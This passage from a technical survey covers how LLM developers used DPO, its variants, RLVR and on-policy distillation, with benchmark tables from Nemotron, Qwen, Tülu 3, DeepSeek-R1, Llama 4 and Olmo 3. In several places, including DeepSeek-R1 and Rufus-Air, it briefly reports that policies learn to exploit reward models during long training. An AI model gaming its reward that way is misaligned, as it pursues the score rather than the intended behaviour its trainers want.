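| General SFT | 7.99 | 78.3 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO with SFT term | 7.90 | 78.4 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| RPO, round 1 | 8.21 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| RPO, round 2 | 8.31 | 78.6 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
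| RPO, round 3 | 8.22 | 78.7 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

(MMLU tests knowledge and HumanEval tests programming. The IFEval column shows the percentage of prompts on which the model followed every instruction.)

DPO barely changed the model, while the first round of RPO added 16.5 points on IFEval. The RPO stage as a whole worked, but the comparison isn't controlled, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the new loss. RPO started from the DPO model and used 300,000 pairs with looser filtering, whereas DPO used 160,000. Nobody ran a second round of DPO on the larger dataset to see how much that alone would help.

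NVIDIA acknowledges that RPO is related to several published methods, including IPO and cDPO, but RPO is still NVIDIA's own algorithm. Its use shows that not every developer stuck with plain DPO, which is consistent with the idea that developers seldom adopted other people's variants.

### Qwen2 and Qwen2.5

The Chinese company Alibaba combined offline and online training in its Qwen models. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes DPO on a fixed dataset, followed by online DPO with a reward model. In *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the offline stage remains, but GRPO replaces online DPO.

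One of the two stages of Qwen2.5's training used offline DPO for math, coding, instruction following and logical reasoning, where the team could check answers but they were hard to judge with a reward model. The SFT model wrote new answers, and the team labeled those that passed the checks "chosen" and those that failed "rejected". Because the answers came from the SFT model, the pairs were on-policy when training began. The team trained on about 150,000 pairs for one epoch at a learning rate of 7e-7.

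The team then used GRPO with a reward model to improve qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness. The model being trained generated eight answers to each prompt, and the team prioritized prompts whose answers received the most varied scores. This suits GRPO, which gets no learning signal from a group of answers with identical rewards.

Neither recipe took a loss or loss term from the DPO variants, but both used an unusual optimizer designed to limit the damage that preference training does to a model's other abilities. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) introduced the optimizer and also tested it with IPO and KTO on an earlier Qwen model.

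*Online Merging Optimizers* reports MT-Bench scores of 7.06 for IPO and 7.18 for KTO with a standard optimizer, and 7.34 and 7.42 with one version of its new optimizer. Both variants were thus known to work with the new optimizer, but Alibaba still used DPO for its offline stage.

### Tülu 3

The Allen Institute trained Tülu 3 with SFT, then length-normalized DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. *Tulu 3* is unusually informative because the team published its data, code and many of its failed experiments.

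For the DPO stage, the Tülu 3 team collected four answers to each prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate them. The choice of judge hardly mattered, since models trained on ratings from five judges, including the open Llama 3.1 70B, had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. Using new prompts helped more than making extra pairs from old ones. Including answers from Tülu 3's own SFT model also helped.

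DPO accounted for most of the improvement after SFT. The 8B model's average over 12 benchmarks rose from 60.1 to 64.4 with DPO and then to 64.8 with RLVR. The 70B model's average rose from 72.6 to 75.9 with DPO and then to 76.0 with RLVR. RLVR had a clearer effect on the skills it targeted, raising the 8B model's GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%. But the 8B model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 with DPO and then to 85.5 with RLVR, even though its average rose at both stages.

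The team chose DPO over PPO for preference training mainly because it needed less compute. In a direct comparison, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about four hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. PPO's scores were similar or slightly lower, though the team hadn't tuned it much. The team also cut DPO's memory use by storing the reference model's log-probabilities and processing the two answers in a pair separately, which weakens the case for variants that drop the reference model.

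Tülu 3 is the only one of these recipes whose developers report testing a well-known variant, SimPO, as a candidate for the final model. They rejected the full algorithm but drew on the SimPO paper for the settings of the length-normalized DPO used in the released model. The loss may also come from that paper. The captions to the hyperparameter tables credit it to the SimPO paper (Meng et al.), but the footnote credits the original DPO paper.

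### How much the recipes took from the variants

| Model | Preference training | Uptake from the variants |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Offline DPO | None |
| Tülu 2 | Offline DPO | None |
| Nemotron-4 340B | DPO with SFT term, then RPO | Whole algorithm, but NVIDIA's own |
| Qwen2 | Offline DPO, then online DPO | None |
| Llama 3 | DPO in six rounds | One ingredient: log-likelihood term |
| Qwen2.5 | Offline DPO, then GRPO | None |
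| Tülu 3 | Length-normalized DPO, then RLVR | One ingredient: length normalization |

Six of the seven models fit the pattern of plain DPO plus single ingredients. Adding an SFT term or dividing by length takes about a line of code, and both ideas predate the variants that popularized them. This makes NVIDIA's SFT term hard to classify, since the team presents it as a response to its own observations and cites no earlier method.

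SimPO appeared in May 2024, only two months before Meta published the Llama 3 recipe, so its absence there is not evidence that it performs poorly. IPO and KTO had been available for longer, but Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba don't report having tried either for these models. They may have tested both and found no benefit, or they may not have tested them.

Counterexamples are easy to find among models that researchers released to demonstrate their own methods. Meng and colleagues, for example, used SimPO to train a Gemma model that reached 25th place on Chatbot Arena. Under the definition used here, this counts as uptake of a whole algorithm, but only by its inventors. A stronger counterexample would be a developer adopting someone else's variant for a major release. None of these seven recipes is such a case, but they come from only five developers, all of which chose to publish, so other developers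 may have done so.

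## Training recipes published since 2025

Since 2025, the leading published recipes have relied mainly on online reinforcement learning for post-training, and have reduced DPO to a minor stage or dropped it. Few developers have adopted a DPO variant in that time, and those few mostly make smaller models.

### RLVR on a math problem

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer:

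$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big(v(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

In the simplest version, $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* named the method, though others had already trained models this way for math alone.

Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives 210. One training step with GRPO goes as follows:

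1. The policy writes four solutions and puts each final answer in a marked box. Three of the answers are 210 and one is 200.
2. A program extracts the boxed numbers and compares them with 210. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.
3. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average of 0.75. Each correct solution gets an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73.
4. The update makes every token of the correct solutions more likely and every token of the wrong one less likely.
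5. The updated policy writes solutions to the next batch of problems.

As the model improves from one correct solution in four to three, the largest advantage in magnitude shifts from the only correct solution to the only incorrect one. The training signal therefore follows the model's current weaknesses, whereas a stored preference pair contains the same two answers however much the model has improved.

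RLVR suits online training mainly because a program can score new answers as fast as the model writes them, which human judges can't do. Unlike a reward model, the program also stays just as accurate when the policy moves far from the reference model, so training can run much longer. But a program that compares final answers gives full reward to a lucky guess, and it works only where a correct answer is easy to recognize.

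The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes RLVR as removing both the reward-model stage of RLHF and the contrastive loss of DPO. Most RLVR systems do remove both. RLVR made fixed datasets unattractive, but it doesn't require giving up DPO's loss. In Meta's experiments, online DPO on automatically checked math answers did as well as GRPO.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes two models, both built on DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter V3 base model. The first, R1-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning and no SFT, because DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. It was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside designated tags.

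Each training step of R1-Zero used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps, while the offline DPO stage of Qwen2.5 used about 150,000 pairs. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The training was slightly off-policy. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at once and split them into 16 batches, so the last batch came from a policy 15 updates old. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Both choices fit the experiments in which slightly stale data did little harm and updating the reference model could help.

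DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model for reasoning because it had seen policies learn to exploit such models during long training runs. It also left proofs out of its math data because their correctness is hard to determine.

R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages. The full R1 went through four stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long, readable solutions, a step it calls a cold start.
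2. It ran reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, plus a reward for staying in one language.
3. It sampled many answers from the resulting model, kept the best and mixed them with general data. This gave about 800,000 examples for another round of SFT, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, this time adding reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

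| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after cold start | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After first RL stage | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After second SFT | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

In the last stage, DeepSeek used online training against a reward model, which raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 25.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 16.7. Most variant papers reported gains of a few points over DPO on these benchmarks. The result shows that a leading developer could get strong chat results without DPO or any of its variants. It doesn't show that DPO would have done worse, because DeepSeek didn't compare this stage with an offline one, and a high score on either benchmark is doubtful evidence of quality.

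DeepSeek still used preference pairs, training its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 of them labeled by its V3 model. It kept only pairs with a clear winner and selected them so that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. This selection addressed length bias, which several DPO variants correct for by changing the loss.

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

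*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) treats R1 as the point where large-scale reinforcement learning became the main driver of post-training. (Finbarr Timbers worked with Lambert on the Allen Institute's models.) R1 gave reinforcement learning a larger role, but the methods weren't new. DeepSeek had combined SFT and GRPO in V3 a month earlier, and Tülu 3 had used RLVR as a short final stage.

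### Llama 4

Meta relied on DPO for Llama 3 but shifted its emphasis to online reinforcement learning nine months later. Meta's post *The Llama 4 herd* (April 5, 2025) describes the new order as light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO.

Meta's reason was that SFT and DPO can "over-constrain" a model, restricting its exploration during reinforcement learning and lowering its accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and math. A likely mechanism is that earlier training makes the model's answers less varied. If the model answers a problem the same way every time, its attempts all succeed or all fail, and they give an algorithm like GRPO no training signal.

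Meta took several steps to keep that signal strong. It used Llama models to identify easy examples and removed more than half of the SFT data. For Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training, it removed 95% of that data. During reinforcement learning, Meta repeatedly used the current model to filter the prompts and kept only those of medium or high difficulty.

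Meta applied DPO last in Llama 4's post-training, after online RL, so it couldn't interfere with exploration during RL. Meta used it for "corner cases related to model response quality" and to balance intelligence with conversational ability. Tülu 3 used the reverse order, with DPO before RL.

Meta published no scores to support the change and mentions no DPO variant, so it is unclear how much harm SFT and DPO did or whether a different offline loss would have avoided it. IPO's fixed target margin, for example, might limit how much the model's answers narrow.

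*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon post-trained a public 106-billion-parameter base model, using about 9 million SFT examples. The team concluded that SFT builds capabilities and is more than a warm-up. The reinforcement learning stage that followed had mixed results, raising the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 5.3 points but lowering the AIME 2025 score from 90.8% to 88.0%. These results fit both Amazon's view that SFT contributed most of the improvement and Meta's concern that heavy SFT leaves less for reinforcement learning to gain.

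### Distilling specialists into one model

By 2026, developers were finding that reinforcement learning for coding could make a model worse at something else, and that a single run covering every skill was hard to manage. Several began to train a separate specialist model for each area and then combine the specialists through multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD).

The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the approach for a model with 309 billion parameters, described in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). After general SFT, Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train teachers for areas including coding, search, math and safety. It then trained one student on all of them. The student writes its own answer to a prompt, the teacher for that area reads the answer, and each token gets an advantage:

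$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose there are only three possible next tokens:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.69 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

If the student writes A, the update makes A less likely in that context. If it writes B, B becomes more likely, and if it writes C, there is nothing to correct because the two models agree. This feedback is much more detailed than GRPO's, which would give every token in the answer the same advantage. By default, Xiaomi also adds an advantage based on the final result, such as GRPO's, so the student can learn from the outcome as well as the teacher.

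On average, this distillation training minimizes the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, the model that the student is meant to match. RLHF penalizes the same kind of divergence, but measures it against a reference model that the policy is supposed to improve on.

Xiaomi published the student's scores before and after distillation, along with those of the best teacher. The table gives five of its 12 benchmarks:

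| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (math) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched or beat the best teacher on eight of the 12. Xiaomi describes the method as preserving the strongest teacher's performance in every area, which overstates this result. The student recovered less than a third of the possible gain in web search, and its creative writing got worse. (The "best teacher" for creative writing was the student itself before distillation.)

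DeepSeek scaled up the method for its next major model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than ten teachers, each trained with SFT and reinforcement learning in its own area. DeepSeek also measures the gap between student and teacher differently. Xiaomi's formula uses only the token the student wrote, which gives −0.92, +0.69 or 0 in the example above. DeepSeek compares the full probability distributions, which gives a KL divergence of 0.25 whichever token the student writes. It found the single-token estimate noisy and often unstable.

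Comparing the models' probabilities across a full vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens takes a lot of memory. DeepSeek therefore stores each teacher's final internal states, which take much less space, and reconstructs the probabilities as needed.

NVIDIA adopted the approach too. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes SFT and RLVR followed by repeated distillation from specialized teachers. According to Lambert and Timbers, there were two rounds and more than ten teachers. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, they highlight NVIDIA's finding that teachers trained in very different ways did not combine well. NVIDIA hypothesizes that a teacher gives unreliable guidance on text unlike its own. Using the student's own answers keeps the data on-policy, but those answers may be unfamiliar to the teacher.

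Distillation can also go on too long. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined. Of the two models, only Super had this distillation stage.

The method has spread beyond these three developers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) places the coding model KAT-Coder-V2 in the same family. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes an engineering model that learned from four teachers. Its loss uses the KL divergence in the other direction, from teacher to student, and tracks only the teacher's 32 most likely tokens individually.

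The distillation step uses no preference pairs. It also avoids the coverage problem of offline DPO, since the student receives feedback on whatever it writes. Preferences can still shape the teachers. Xiaomi, for example, had an AI judge score answers for helpfulness and safety against written criteria, and used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Other recipes from 2026

Not every developer uses on-policy distillation. Lambert and Timbers summarize three recipes from early and mid-2026 that were built mainly around reinforcement learning:

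- **GLM-5**, from the Chinese company Z.ai, went through SFT and then separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. Distillation across stages helped it retain earlier skills.
- **Kimi K2.5**, from Moonshot AI, also in China, had SFT on text alone and then reinforcement learning on text and images together.
- **MAI-Thinking-1**, from Microsoft, started with three specialists trained by reinforcement learning. Microsoft fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' written solutions, then ran reinforcement learning on it once more.

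Microsoft's approach shows that ordinary SFT can combine specialist models. Xiaomi argues that training the student model on its own answers avoids a mismatch between the training data and what the student later writes. Timbers is unsure how much better that works in practice.

Amazon's Rufus-Air helps test whether reinforcement learning is only for the largest developers, because Chang and colleagues designed the recipe for teams outside frontier labs. DPO's low cost should matter most to such teams, but the recipe has no DPO stage. After SFT, it has six reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, coding, instruction following and agent tasks, then a final RLHF stage for open-ended quality.

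They ordered these stages mostly by how easily the model could exploit the reward. Math and coding came first because a program can check the answers, and the preference reward came last, which left the model the least time to exploit it. The RLHF stage raised the score on a newer version of Arena-Hard from 83.1% to 89.1% for difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. As with R1, the recipe used online training where it might have used DPO.

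### Why DPO dropped out

In their Interconnects discussion, Lambert and Timbers say that DPO began to disappear from leading recipes with R1, although the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 kept it. Timbers attributes the decline to developers moving preferences into the reward used for reinforcement learning, so they no longer needed a separate stage.

Lambert suggests a further reason. Olmo 3's SFT data came largely from other developers' models, whose outputs differ a lot from what its own base model would write. Training on this data leaves flaws that DPO can correct. When a lab generates SFT data with its own models, the trained model has fewer of these flaws, so DPO has less to fix. If Lambert is right, DPO's usefulness depends on how a developer gets its data, and a better loss would not have kept DPO in frontier recipes.

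No controlled experiment supports either explanation. Timbers suspects that fashion played a part, noting that NVIDIA saw large gains from a traditional RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super after such stages had become unpopular. Lambert still thinks DPO is an efficient choice for a team building its first recipe.

### Variants in smaller developers' models

Offline preference training lasted longer among developers outside the leading group, some of whom used a complete variant. The details of the next six models are less certain than those above and are worth checking against the developers' own reports.

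Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, with anchored preference optimization (APO). Its basic form, APO-Zero, is one of the pointwise losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APO\text{-}Zero}} = 1 - \sigma(\beta r_w) + \sigma(\beta r_l)$$

For the worked pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.876. If both responses became less probable, lowering both log-ratios by 5, the loss would rise to 0.882, whereas DPO's loss would stay the same. APO-Zero had mixed results against DPO in that comparison, so its selection doesn't mean it is the best variant.

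LG's EXAONE 4.0 used SimPER, which maximizes the chosen answer's average probability per token minus the rejected answer's. For the worked pair, that difference is $0.497 - 0.368 = 0.129$. SimPER has no reference model and no $\beta$ or target margin to tune, which is useful because the other methods are so sensitive to their settings.

Liquid AI's LFM2 used length-normalized DPO, as Tülu 3 had.

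Two other developers used methods from their own researchers. The Swiss model Apertus was trained with quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), which converts an answer's reward into the share of the reference model's answers that have a lower reward. QRPO then fits the policy to that number by regression, without needing preference pairs. Cohere trained Command A with self-improving robust preference optimization (SRPO), which uses preference pairs to teach a model both to answer a prompt and to improve an existing answer.

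Mistral's Ministral 3 used online DPO, so it belongs with the online methods even though the loss is familiar.

SmolLM3 and EXAONE 4.0 are general-purpose models, each trained with a complete variant developed by another team. The 2023 and 2024 recipes include no such case. The two releases show that research on variants had some practical use, although neither model was at the frontier.

### Uptake since 2025

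| Model | Developer | Date | Offline preference stage | Loss | Uptake from the variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Jan 2025 | None listed | | None reported |
| Command A | Cohere | Mar 2025 | Yes | SRPO | Whole algorithm, but Cohere's own |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Apr 2025 | Light, after RL | DPO | None reported |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | Jul 2025 | After SFT | APO | Whole algorithm |
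| EXAONE 4.0 | LG | Jul 2025 | After RL | SimPER | Whole algorithm |
| LFM2 | Liquid AI | Jul 2025 | After SFT | Length-normalized DPO | One ingredient |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Sep 2025 | After SFT | QRPO | Whole algorithm, but largely in-house |
| Ministral 3 | Mistral | Dec 2025 | None; online DPO | | None reported |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | Dec 2025 | None listed | | None reported |
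| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | Jan 2026 | None listed | | None reported |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Jan 2026 | None listed | | None reported |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | Feb 2026 | None listed | | None reported |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Apr 2026 | None listed | | None reported |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | Jun 2026 | None listed | | None reported |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | Jun 2026 | None listed | | None reported |
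| Rufus-Air | Amazon | Sep 2026 | None listed | | None reported |

"None listed" means only that the published outline of the recipe has no such stage. The developer may still have used the method. For example, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) outlines SFT, reinforcement learning on many tasks at once, and RLHF. This outline may omit smaller steps and failed experiments, and NVIDIA had used DPO in earlier Nemotron models.

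DeepSeek's training software supports DPO as well as PPO and GRPO, so the company could easily have tested DPO for R1. The entries for GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MAI-Thinking-1 are even weaker evidence because they come from Lambert and Timbers' short summaries. In recipes with many teachers, a developer could also train one of ten specialists with a DPO variant and never mention it.

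## A finding traced from paper to model: delta learning in Olmo 3

Published recipes rarely explain where an idea came from or what it took to make it work. Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute released in late 2025, is an exception. The institute published its data, code and intermediate models, and two of the researchers later described how an academic result called delta learning became part of the final recipe. Delta learning concerns which answers to put in a preference pair and leaves DPO's loss unchanged.

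### The hypothesis

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than the quality of the chosen one, which people building preference data usually try to maximize. If so, preference training could improve a model using pairs of answers that are both worse than its own, even though SFT on the chosen answers would hurt it or at best do nothing.

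They illustrated this with the GSM8K math test. The student was the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, and the training answers came from Llama models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, which score 75.7% and 44.4% on the test.

| Training | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
| SFT on the 3B model's answers | 70.3 |
| SFT on the 1B model's answers | 46.4 |
| DPO, 3B answers chosen over 1B answers | 81.5 |

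The 3B model is only slightly weaker than the student here, but the student's score still rose to 79.8% when the chosen answers came from an even weaker model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that scores 66.2%.

In a toy experiment that isolates the effect, Llama 3.2 3B initially used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO with three-heading answers preferred to two-heading ones, it used 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1. DPO pushed the model beyond the range in the data, in whichever direction the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones. This helps when the preferred answers are better, but it is a problem when they differ in something incidental, such as length.

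### Weak pairs against Tülu 3's data

The main experiment replaced the preference data of Tülu 3. The original recipe drew answers from a pool of 22 models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and judging the answers with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student model but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and used no judge.

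| Preference data | Loss | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | DPO | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | DPO | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | DPO | 63.4 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | SimPO | 62.4 |
| Same Qwen answers, relabeled by GPT-4o | DPO | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | DPO | 63.0 |

The cheap preference pairs performed as well as the expensive ones. SimPO scored a point lower than DPO on the same pairs, even though the team tried 32 combinations of settings for SimPO. Switching among the three weak datasets changed the score by up to 4.1 points.

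To measure the effect of the gap, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Larger gaps produced better students up to a gap of about 0.55, after which the benefit leveled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse than it was before training. In these two cases, both the chosen and rejected answers became less likely during training, as in likelihood displacement. They suspect that this is especially harmful when even the rejected answers are much better than the student's own.

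Preference pairs can also weaken a skill if the model that wrote the preferred answers is worse at it. The student's average on six safety benchmarks fell from 93.2 to 85.5 after training on the best weak pairs, compared with 87.3 after training on Tülu 3's data. The loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so preferring the larger model's answers probably made the student easier to jailbreak too.

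### Why a gap can be enough

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a vector $\theta$ that sorts random points $x$ into two classes. Two teachers label each point, and training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label $y_c$ and lowers that of the worse teacher's label $y_r$. Each update is proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, so points on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over all points, the update has the direction

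$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the true vector, and the teachers' vectors have cosines of 0.59 and 0.31 with the true one. The difference between the teachers' vectors therefore has a component of 0.28 toward the true vector, even though either teacher alone would make the student worse. The rest of the difference is error, but in high dimensions it is usually largely unrelated to the student's own errors. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers improve the student.

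The improvement doesn't last if training goes on too long. The student eventually points in the direction of the difference between the teachers, and in this example it would then be right only about 57% of the time if the teachers' errors are unrelated. The theory also treats those errors as random directions, but two language models from the same family can differ systematically.

### How Olmo 3 used the idea

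Four of the paper's seven authors, including Scott Geng, also co-wrote the Olmo 3 report. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in two main versions. Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and then RLVR.

For Think, the team couldn't easily reuse Tülu 3's method, because few open models produced visible reasoning and a judge needs a varied pool to choose from. On a development version of the 7B model, further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B lowered the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO that paired chosen answers from Qwen3 32B with rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B raised it to 72.9.

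The Olmo 3 team conjectures that SFT failed because the student had already learned from better data. The chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B, which averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks, so they were not weak in the paper's original sense. The team therefore used the paper's claim about contrast but did not test its more surprising claim that weak answers are enough.

DPO also left the model in a better position for reinforcement learning:

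| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 |

Each score comes from a single evaluation run, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Still, the result is in tension with Meta's concern that DPO before reinforcement learning restricts exploration. DPO made Olmo 3's output less varied, but it raised the model's chance of solving a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts.

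For Instruct, the team first tried the older method with newer models and a newer GPT judge, but this gave no improvement over the preference data from OLMo 2, the previous generation. They concluded that nearly all the models in the pool had become good, which left little contrast between the answers in a pair. So they made the rejected answers worse by ensuring that two of the four answers to each prompt came from weaker models and always rejecting the lowest-rated one.

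| Preference data for a development version of Instruct 7B | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Updated models and judge | 55.4 |
| Updated, with weaker models included | 56.3 |
| Updated, with the worst answer rejected as well | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs together | 60.4 |

### Obstacles between paper and model

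Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, list problems that the original experiments had not prepared them for. One was that models trained on other companies' output introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The team filtered out chosen answers that mentioned other developers but did not filter the rejected answers, reasoning that a flawed rejected answer might provide a useful contrast.

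Length was a bigger problem. Larger models tend to write more, and in a fifth of the unjudged pairs the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Olmo 3 already used length-normalized DPO, so dividing by length evidently didn't remove the bias. The team limited the length difference to 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn data. This lowered some math scores, but in informal tests the team almost always preferred the more concise model. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model that started out more concise also scored better. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that this model made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer.

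The mix of prompts was harder to get right. Using more code prompts lowered the score on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, from 68.5 to 51.7. Removing instruction-following prompts lowered it to 48.3. Geng and Lambert summed up the experience on a slide as "Prompt mixing = wtf". The team had no theory to explain such results, so it wrote nine candidate mixes by hand and kept the one that worked best.

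The best amount of data also varied by benchmark. Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic benchmark stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while a math competition score was still rising. The team therefore tuned dataset size along with the learning rate.

Academic experiments usually fix the starting model, but at the institute the SFT stage was changing at the same time as the DPO stage. One SFT checkpoint scored lower than another but was the much better model after DPO. Choosing the checkpoint with the higher SFT score would have been a mistake, which the team could discover only by running both stages.

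Larger runs then failed for reasons unrelated to preferences. The fixes included changing the settings for communication between chips and the way the model was split across them. A new loss would face most of the same obstacles, so a gain of a point or two in a paper may not justify the work.

### Later tests of delta learning

The strongest challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. If all the chosen answers come from one model and all the rejected ones from another, the student can learn to recognize the models instead of the quality. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the two models' answers that have some irrelevant feature, such as headings. Someone who looked only at that feature could identify the chosen answer with accuracy

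$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model used headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, headings alone would distinguish their answers with 75% accuracy, and collecting more pairs wouldn't reduce that. In one of the datasets, formatting alone perfectly separated the chosen math answers from the rejected ones.

Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on judged answers from many models raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training it on answers from a single pair of models, such as Qwen3 32B preferred over Qwen3 0.6B, lowered that score by a mean of 0.1 points across the pairs. Geng and colleagues had earlier found that a single pair worked as well as judged data for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The studies used different student models and mostly different pairs, so it is unclear why their results conflict. Using answers from nine models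 without a judge helped three of four students, but still fell well short of the judged data. Olmo 3 Instruct combined single-pair and judged data, so it did not rely on one pair alone, which may be why it gained more.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got more favorable results with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Pairs from two weak models worked about as well as correct and incorrect answers from DeepSeek-R1. Widening the gap barely affected math but improved science and coding. The model's math score also rose when they trained it to prefer incorrect answers to correct ones. They infer that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Alternatively, some of the gain may be unrelated to the gap, although reversing the preference hurt performance in Geng and colleagues' own test.

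Pairing two models from the same family doesn't guarantee a useful pair either. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training a stronger student to prefer a 7B search model's outputs over a 3B search model's lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

### Similar data, different losses

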